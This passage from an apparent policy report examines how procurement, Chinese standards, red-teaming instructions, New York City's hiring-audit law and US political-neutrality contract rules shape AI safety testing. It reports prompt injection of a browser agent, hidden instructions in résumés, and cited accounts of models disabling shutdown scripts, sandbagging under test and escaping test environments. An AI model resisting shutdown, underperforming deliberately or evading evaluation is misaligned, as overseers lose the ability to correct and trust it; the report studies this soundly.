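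The other condition is that the product adds no new risk, and products with tools often do. A bad answer in a chat window takes effect only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent can send the email or issue the refund itself. In 2025, security researchers found that a malicious web page could give commands to the agent built into Perplexity's Comet browser, and that some attacks could extract data from services connected to it. A test of the model alone, without the browser or connected accounts, could not have measured that damage. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself, although Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks.

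The buyer can add risks too. If the airline lets the agent issue refunds of up to $5,000, the model developer and the software company may not have tested it with that limit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* makes customers responsible for controlling security, privacy and compliance risks in their own organisations. A supplier's audit doesn't remove that responsibility, and only the airline knows all its own rules.

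The reply is therefore strongest for help with biological weapons, which depends mostly on what the model knows, and weakest for unauthorised actions and hidden mistakes. Cyberattacks fall in between, because access to the right tools could make a capable model much more dangerous. In a questionnaire, a buyer might sensibly ask for the developer's results on biological weapons and the supplier's own results on everything the finished agent can do. For hidden mistakes, the airline could ask the supplier to disable the refund tool in a test system and show what the agent reports.

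A small buyer may lack the leverage to get these answers, especially from a supplier with thousands of customers. Buyers can gain some leverage by agreeing on a common form, as universities have with HECVAT. Adding one question about hidden mistakes to that form would put the question to hundreds of suppliers. Large buyers can write a requirement into the contract, as the US government has done with political neutrality.

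## Red teams that work from a list

A regulator can go further than a buyer and set a test's contents and pass mark, as China does for chatbots and other generative AI services. Interviews with testers there suggest that red teams given a list of forbidden outputs can end up looking only for those outputs. A separate experiment measured how much a red team's instructions affect what it finds.

### How testers in China describe their work

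Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or did closely related work. Ten worked at technology companies, five were university researchers and two worked on government projects.

Two red teamers described working from lists of words. One tests a bot that writes comments under users' posts at a large social media platform. The team's four members divide a list of keywords among themselves and discuss only those keywords, with no broader goal. The other, an outside expert on risk management, red-teamed a government-developed chatbot. Government agencies and companies that monitor online opinion had compiled a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, and the expert was given this list and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them.

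A list like this might catch an insult from the airline's customer-service agent, but it would miss false promises, hidden mistakes and unequal treatment, which can all occur without a sensitive word.

An engineer who works on AI-generated content for an e-commerce platform said the company tests to avoid being the least compliant in its industry. Safety violations were common, the engineer said, and regulators were unlikely to single the company out. It would "aim to be the second least" compliant, because being the safest would make the product worse for customers. If a regulator punishes only the worst offender, a company needs to do only slightly better than one competitor, and if every company reasons this way, they can all test very little.

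Ren and colleagues call this "organizational mediocracy", in which a company removes the worst problems to avoid punishment and then stops. This is close to symbolic compliance, although the company runs some real tests.

Some managers also seemed to care more about the tests going well than about learning from them. In many exercises, a red team attacks a system while a blue team defends it. Two testers whose firms red-team other companies' systems said people above them wanted the blue team to win. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the blue team should win because that would avoid trouble later.

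The other tester's team attacked a weather-forecasting system and made it produce fake disaster warnings. The leaders at first thought the warnings might be useful for promotion on social media. But the team also found it could get into the back end and pause the sensors linked to the AI. The blue team couldn't fix this because the flaw was in the system's architecture. The leaders were furious and ordered the testers to stop.

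The timing of the tests helps explain this reaction. Red-teaming often began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before its release. At that stage, a serious flaw can mean a redesign and a missed launch date. A banned word is much easier to fix, since a filter can remove it without changing the rest of the product. Companies under pressure to launch may therefore prefer red teams to look for the failures on a list, even when no regulator requires it.

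The red teams also had little power. One had six junior members facing 17 senior engineers, and another consisted of four part-time interns. The e-commerce engineer thought Microsoft and Baidu were in a position to emphasise security, while companies trying to catch up cared mainly about avoiding mistakes and keeping their traffic. For those companies, competition may limit safety testing more than compliance work does.

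Other companies went further than the rules required. One that makes AI for schoolchildren tests for misleading answers that its staff describe as "not good" rather than harmful. Another arranged for a counsellor to follow up with users who showed signs of distress during tests of a therapy product.

Lists have advantages too. A manager on the government chatbot told testers to use their imaginations and avoid any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. If the manager was wrong, nobody would have found out, whereas testers working from a checklist of known attacks would have tried them.

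These interviews show that such practices exist, but not how common they are. Ren and colleagues recruited people through social networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to introduce others, so the participants may share employers or opinions. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The most striking accounts each come from one or two people, and the study relies on what they said rather than on company records.

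### The rules behind the lists

Ren and colleagues don't trace these two lists to a particular rule, but Chinese rules encourage companies to keep such lists. In 2023 the government issued the Interim Measures, which directly regulate generative AI services. Technical documents support the Measures with more specific and practical requirements, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

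China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, writes many of these documents. Regulators refer to its specifications when they enforce the rules, though TC260 is not itself a regulator. In 2024, its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* listed more than 30 risks. Some, such as biased algorithms, leaked personal data and copyright infringement, are familiar in other countries, while others concern how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system and history.

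The version now in force is SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from China's market regulator and its standards agency. Its number is GB/T 45654-2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. These are its main requirements for keywords and test questions:

| What a company needs | Minimum size or coverage | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 17 risk categories | Update it weekly |
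| Bank of test questions | All 31 risk categories | Use it for continuing checks |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 questions | Refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 |
| Legitimate questions it should answer | 500 questions | Refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 |

Under the tests in the last two rows, a chatbot that refused every question would pass on dangerous questions but fail on legitimate ones, so a company can't comply by making its product useless. The service can make up to 15 mistakes in each sample of 300 and still pass.

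These numbers make the standard much more specific than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which sets no limit on wrong answers. A fixed pass mark also counters the e-commerce engineer's attitude, because it does not depend on how badly competitors behave. The engineer was interviewed under earlier rules, since the study came out in the month the standard took effect.

The remedy works only if someone enforces the pass mark. In the notes to *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of the standard, the Georgetown University research centre CSET writes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in China's AI industry.

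A simple pass rate also counts all mistakes equally. A chatbot that wrongly answered the 15 most dangerous questions in the sample would get the same score as one that wrongly answered the 15 mildest. The pass rate also doesn't show how a chatbot would handle problems that the question bank leaves out.

### Newer guidance on loss of control

Chinese guidance now covers much more than forbidden content. In September 2026, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* described models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities, refuse users' instructions, and take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation. Misalignment evaluations test for this kind of behaviour.

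TC260 refers to industry reports of three such problems. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or disguised their actions. Others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee acknowledges that this behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable.

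The framework also covers dangerous capabilities. TC260 warns that AI lets attackers carry out complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task might attack another system to finish it.

This concern had been growing. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found increasing attention to loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in a Chinese standards roadmap a year earlier.

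However, the framework is guidance rather than binding law, according to the law professor Wen Yuheng in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on a Chinese-language news site. Wen added that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, and that following it could win users' trust. A company might therefore start testing for loss of control to protect itself from future criticism.

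For now, the standard's pass marks measure whether a chatbot refuses some questions and answers others. A model could meet both and still sabotage its own shutdown, since neither test puts it in a situation where it could do so. New official tests may not cover this soon. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark to address concerns including data leaks and invented answers.

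A company with a fixed number of testers could favour testing content over loss of control, because the requirements for content are definite and the guidance on loss of control is voluntary. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work would predict this, but neither the interviews nor the rules show how any company divides its budget.

### Few results reach the public

Chinese developers publish very little about their tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on a count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

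SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of these releases, or 3.6%. For nine of those 31, or 1.1% of all the releases, the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information, but no result for the specific model.

The companies may have tested many of the other models privately. Chinese rules make this likely for models behind public chatbots, and a company that tests to satisfy a regulator has little reason to publish the results. The count also starts two years before the Interim Measures. With an average of about 95 releases per company, many are probably model variants that the developer did not test separately.

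Outside tests also exist, but they are often hard to use. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the work of CAICT, a Chinese state research institute that released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Its tests of Chinese models have identified high risks, but most of the reported results are anonymous, so buyers usually can't tell which models to avoid.

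The SemiAnalysis count is therefore strong evidence that these developers are secretive about their testing, but weak evidence that they neglect it. We can't tell from the count whether they test for banned words but not cyberattacks, or test for both and publish neither.

### An experiment that changed only the instructions

A red team that works from a list might miss failures because of the list, or because its testers are inexperienced or their boss is nervous. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of instructions by using AI models as the testers.

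The researchers first reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others gave detailed categories of harm with criteria for each. They chose five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model then rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions.

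For physical harm, the broad instructions named only that category. The mid-level instructions named loss of life, and the most specific were to focus on step-by-step directions for making ricin, a poison.

The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each of the 45 versions and used them against five target models, making 22,500 attacks. It refined its prompts using an existing automated method with fixed settings. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack. Some replies failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 to analyse.

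| Kind of harm | Broad instructions | Middle level | Specific instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

On average, broad and specific instructions both worked better than those in between. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between freedom and focus. Broad instructions let the attacker try whatever seems most likely to work, without having to mention anything a model has learned to refuse. Specific instructions remove that freedom but give the attacker a definite target. Instructions in between may limit the attacker's freedom without providing a clear enough target.

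The average combines three harms, though, and specific instructions did better than the middle level only for psychological harm. For the other two, the attacker succeeded less often each time the instructions became narrower.

The researchers think that focus helps or hurts depending on how well the model guards the target and how narrow the search becomes. The results for GLM-5.2, one of the more heavily guarded models, support this. Broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with only about 5% for the two narrower levels. Such a model can easily recognise a prompt that is openly about poison.

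Other features of the instructions also mattered:

| Feature | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Short instructions | 18.0% |
| Medium-length instructions | 14.9% |
| Long instructions | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

Definitions were associated with fewer successes and examples with more, although both make a vague idea clearer. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition sets a boundary and may trigger a refusal. A definition could also lead to fewer successes for a human team if testers stopped pursuing anything that fell just outside it.

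The evidence on definitions is weaker than the evidence on detail. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, so something else about those sets could explain the difference. The effect of definitions was also the least statistically certain of the four they tested (p = 0.042).

Changing the kind of harm testers looked for typically altered the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model, which altered them by a factor of 1.31. A company that reports a low attack success rate may therefore have a safe model, or it may have told its testers to look for a harm the model handles well.

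The main patterns held when the researchers used an unnamed, more advanced model as the attacker and then as a target. But human testers might respond to instructions differently, and the results depend on one model's judgment of what counts as harmful. The success rate also measures how many attacks worked rather than how many different weaknesses they exposed, so ten versions of the same trick would count as ten successes.

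### Using a list without being limited by it

None of the experiment's instructions told the attacker to satisfy a regulator or prevent a scandal, and none consisted of a list of banned words. Applying its results to the red teams in China therefore requires some inference.

The interviews describe testers who looked only for listed words, and the experiment shows that instructions can substantially change results even when the attacker and its method stay the same. Together they suggest that a list limits what a red team can find. They don't show that narrow instructions always make tests weak, since the highest success rate in the experiment's comparison of harms and levels of detail came from specific instructions about psychological harm. If a company already knows which failure it is worried about, precise instructions with good examples may be the best way to find it.

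A company could use both approaches. The airline's software supplier might keep a list of known failures, such as insults and leaked passport numbers, and test for them after every change to the agent. The supplier could also give a separate group broad instructions and enough time to explore. If that group found that the agent hides failed refunds, the supplier could add the problem to the list with a few worked examples. Without the second group, the list would grow only when a regulator, a customer or a journalist found something new.

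Feffer and colleagues recommend that companies disclose their red-teaming instructions along with the results. If the exact wording might help attackers, a company could instead describe the instructions' scope, length, examples and definitions. If the social media platform did this when reporting that its bot had passed, readers would know that four people had searched for a fixed set of words.

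## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor calculate how often the software favours applicants of each sex and race, and to publish the results. The city was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial software. Unlike China's standard for chatbots, the law sets no pass mark.

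### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give people a score, category or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's judgment about whom to hire or promote. Under the city's rule, software meets the second condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A résumé scorer that decides who gets an interview would qualify, but it might not if recruiters gave its score the same weight as work experience.

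An employer may use hiring software covered by the law only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. These duties fall on employers because the city has little power over software vendors based elsewhere.

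Auditors must normally use records of real applicants, so employers have usually used a tool before anyone audits it. An employer new to the tool can rely on other employers' records or test data. The audit therefore comes before that employer's first use, but often long after the vendor released the product.

### How to calculate the impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool selects. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.60.

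Under the federal four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, although it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. In one example from the city's rule, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.82 for women, but only 0.33 for Asian women.

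### What the ratio leaves out

The required calculations don't cover age or disability. A tool could reject most applicants over 50, or mark down people who stammer in a video interview, and still have perfect ratios for sex and race.

The ratios also don't measure how well the tool chooses employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.00 in a large sample. The ratios wouldn't show that applicants could raise their scores by hiding instructions to the software in their résumés. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that an auditor may look at other features of a tool but doesn't have to. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

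Even for sex and race, the ratio can mislead. When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers often use a higher cutoff. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the employer interviews only the 20 with the highest scores, the ratio may not reflect how many men and women get interviews.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
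| Score above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Score in the top 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The audit would report the 1.00, although men are four times as likely to get an interview.

Many applicants also decline to give their sex or race. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much this could matter. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* other applicants gave no details, the group's true selection rate lies between

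*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

These limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to that group. In the earlier example, with 50 unknown applicants, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 20% to 53%, and the impact ratio from 0.40 to 1.07. Among the published audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 under this extreme assumption. The figure was 28% when the researchers assumed that unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

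### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After the researchers ran checks and emailed the employers, they had found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

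Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. The researchers' list also included employers they already knew had posted audits, so a random search might have found fewer than 18. On the other hand, 124 of the 391 employers had no job openings in the city at the time, and the students could not see notices sent only to applicants.

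The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of violations at $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 gives rejected applicants evidence for such a lawsuit. Some auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80. We would expect this if employers withheld poor results, but it doesn't prove that they did.

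Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the ACLU, searched for longer and found 116 audits in 44 reports published by November 2024. Fifty-three percent of these audits had at least one ratio below 0.80, so many unfavourable results did reach the public. All the low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex.

The quality of the audits varied widely. In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of records of real applicants. In some cases they made up applicants' scores with a random-number function, so those audits could not show how the tool treats people.

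### Enforcement and what changed in 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and it relied on complaints from the public. Few applicants would know enough to complain, since they can rarely tell whether software scored them or how much weight the employer gave the score.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found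 one. That sample is too small to estimate a citywide rate, but the difference suggests that the department was missing problems it could have found.

The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department also has more money, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Law firms and auditors profit when employers worry about enforcement, so their warnings are weaker evidence than fines would be. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

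The city also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how hiring software and other algorithms affect the city's own employees. It does not change what private employers must test.

### A market for one test, and a way to avoid it

Local Law 144 created business for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 organisations that had audited tools from 22 vendors. The law requires employers, not vendors, to publish audits, but some vendors published them anyway, presumably because employers wanted to see an audit before buying. A buyer's questionnaire might lead vendors to pay for a test in the same way.

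The law's definitions also gave employers a way to avoid the audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and many may have been right. Whether it applies depends on how much weight an employer gives the software's score, so two companies using identical software could reach different conclusions. An employer could avoid the audit by telling recruiters to give the score a little less weight, without changing the software.

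For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and read the public comments on the city's final draft of the rule. They found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions, while civil-rights groups had asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition, which the city kept.

Some employers stopped using the software instead. One told Wright and colleagues that it used the software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported similar caution. This might protect applicants from a biased tool, but it could also mean they are screened by a biased recruiter whose decisions nobody audits.

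### Whether the required test displaced others

Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read reported results only for the groups the law names. The calculations in the city's rule are a minimum, so employers could have published results for age or disability too. The law therefore did little to prompt employers to publish broader tests.

None of these studies recorded whether employers or vendors had tested for age bias, accuracy or manipulation before July 2023, so their findings are not evidence that the law crowded out such tests. The studies also provide no information about tests for help with weapons, which would have little relevance to a résumé scorer.

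There are some signs that the required audits complement other testing. Several auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues used the law to sell clients training, better data management and other responsible-AI services. One said the audits had got clients thinking about responsible AI. But the auditors earn money from these services, and training doesn't count as testing. In the two-task model, shared data would reduce the work needed for further tests. Auditors often struggled to get records from vendors, but once they had them, they could have checked more than the required ratios with little extra work.

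The law could still crowd out wider testing if employers treated a narrow audit as proof that a tool was fair. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". A customer who believed this might see no need to ask about disability bias. Legal risk could also discourage wider testing, because an employer that never measures age bias has no damaging figure to disclose in court.

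### The case for a narrow duty

Defenders of the law can argue that a single required calculation is better than a general duty to test responsibly. Vague civil-rights laws encouraged the symbolic compliance that Edelman studied. Under Local Law 144, an employer that needs an audit has to produce numbers, and outsiders can check them for errors they couldn't find in a statement that the employer had done "appropriate testing". Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that didn't match the applicant counts in the same table. In 54% of audits, they also found impact ratios above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor compares every group with the group that has the highest rate.

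A standard measure also lets researchers compare tools, and the city can add to it later. An expert whom Groves and colleagues interviewed called the law "the first pancake", meaning that the first one always comes out badly but the later ones are better because of it.

Illinois has taken a broader approach. Since January 2026, it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The ban addresses discrimination directly, while New York's audit only measures it, but a ban alone doesn't specify which tests an employer should run.

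Local Law 144 failed most clearly in its vague scope, so the low number of published audits is a weak argument against narrow duties. The law defined the calculation precisely but let employers decide whether they had to do it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that auditors examine more groups and report results at the cut-off scores employers actually use. These duties would still be specific enough for an outsider to check.

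## A US purchasing rule on political neutrality

New York City used a law to make employers commission a test. The US federal government has tried to influence testing as a customer, through a rule against buying large language models it considers politically biased. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests for political bias within four months of the rule's announcement, though both had worked on the problem before.

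### From an executive order to a contract

President Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025. The official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
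- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

One of Trump's examples was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings. Under the order, if a vendor breaks the contract's terms and fails to fix the problem, the federal agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order does not restrict what companies sell to other customers.

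The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending. OMB's director issued them on 11 December 2025, three weeks late, in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had to put the principles into new contracts immediately and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. They also had to give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

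Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a channel for complaints, and a card describing the model, system or data. They can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias evaluations, or for details of any red-teaming for bias.

A vendor could meet the OMB memo's minimum requirements without testing for political bias, by providing documents that large developers already publish and an email address for complaints. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* described a stronger requirement, that vendors measure and disclose political bias. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

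The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, then spent much of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the June revision, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports on the final version.

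| Version | What the vendor must do | What the vendor risks |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles, with DEI as an example of a dogma | Suspension until it fixes the problem; removal costs with no cap |
| June draft | Follow both principles, without the DEI example | Suspension until it fixes the problem; capped removal costs, after written notice and a chance to fix it |
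| Final clause | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Suspension at any time; removal costs of up to 25% of the order |

If a federal agency terminated a $4 million order for cause over political bias, the vendor could owe up to $1 million in removal costs and would lose the remaining income.

The final clause could lead to tests in two ways. GSA can ask a vendor how it tests for compliance with the "unbiased AI principles". The clause still uses that phrase although GSA cut the list of principles, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). The government can also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses.

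The March draft would let GSA keep its test questions secret. This would make it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test, but also harder for them to know which answers count as failures. China's chatbot standard, by contrast, has a published pass mark.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to add it to a large group of existing contracts in November and then begin formal rulemaking, so the terms could change again.

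### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

OpenAI published its test on 9 October 2025 in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* gives the main details. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, such as immigration, and phrased each topic from five political perspectives. A language model then checked every reply for five faults:

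- dismissing the user's view
- escalating the user's charged language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side better than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason.

OpenAI found that its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, according to a summary by the Civic Tech Field Guide. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than the company's earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies showed signs of political bias. Most questions people ask ChatGPT are presumably not about politics, so a model could be biased in many of its political answers and still have a tiny overall rate.

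Anthropic followed on 13 November with a test based on pairs of opposing requests. An example in eWeek's *Anthropic* pairs a request to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare with a request to argue that the law weakens it. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores lower on even-handedness. The test also measures how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. It has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*.

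*Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% for even-handedness, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same as Claude. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the method now matters more than the scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the grading, which is a weakness in a test where Claude came out well, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes gave a pair of replies good marks when one sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether such a reply counts as bias.

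The test also covers only American politics and single exchanges, according to Plushcap. It could miss a model that starts neutral but adopts the user's views over a long conversation.

Even-handedness can also conflict with truth. Suppose a tester asks for one essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another arguing that they don't. If the model writes two equally persuasive essays, it would look even-handed, but one essay would be false. Adding a correction to the false essay would better meet the truth-seeking principle, but a grader looking for equal treatment might mark the model down. The law firm Baker Botts saw a similar tension in GSA's March draft.

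Researchers can also ask users whether they see a political slant in a model's answers. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many models gave more neutral answers that more users trusted. The study measured perception, and users can be wrong about what is neutral, but it suggests that a model's score could change once a vendor adds its own instructions. GSA's March draft allowed for this by having the government test each system as the vendor had set it up for government users.

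### Whether the order caused the tests

The dates are consistent with the order having some influence. Both companies published after the order and before OMB's memo, when vendors knew the principles but not what agencies would ask for. The order also directed OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing their evaluations, so a company that wanted federal contracts had a good reason to have an evaluation ready. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

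But Anthropic's work on political bias began before the order. Anthropic says it has reported on political bias for every model since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, five months before the order. eWeek dates the company's training for political fairness to early 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

OpenAI's timeline is less clear, because the company called its test the result of a "months-long effort", which could have begun before or after 23 July. *OpenAI is trying to clamp down on ‘bias’ in ChatGPT* places the test at the end of a years-long attempt to answer conservative complaints that ChatGPT was biased. According to Brookings, academics in Munich and elsewhere had also published work on ChatGPT's political bias within months of its launch.

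Both companies cited users when explaining their tests. OpenAI said people can use ChatGPT to learn only if they trust it to be objective. Anthropic said it wanted to treat opposing views fairly, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports. Companies would probably give such reasons with or without federal contracts in mind, so these statements don't show whether the contracts influenced the tests.

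The order most plausibly affected when the companies published and how much detail they gave. There is much less reason to think they would have ignored political bias without it, since public complaints had already made such bias a risk to their brands. Better evidence would come from internal records of when each company assigned staff to the new tests, or from developers that don't seek federal contracts. If those developers also started publishing political-bias tests in late 2025, the order would look less important.

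Nothing in this history shows that political-bias tests displaced tests for weapons or misalignment. The political-bias tests are easy to repeat because a language model does the grading, while tests for biological weapons need scarce experts. They could also help with other work, since Anthropic's method closely resembles the paired complaints that testers can use to look for unequal refunds.

Tests for demographic bias may be more at risk. In the order, Trump lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI, but he also lists discrimination by race or sex as part of DEI. If a company finds that its model treats Black users worse and adjusts it, the company could argue that it is removing discrimination, but a hostile official could call the adjustment ideological. Baker Botts warned that GSA's March draft gave no standard for telling ideological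 content from a legitimate safety measure. A cautious vendor might respond by testing less for bias or publishing fewer of its results.

### What the government asks about weapons and deception

The purchasing documents contain far less about severe risks.

| Document | Political bias | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Deception or unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Both principles | Nothing | Nothing |
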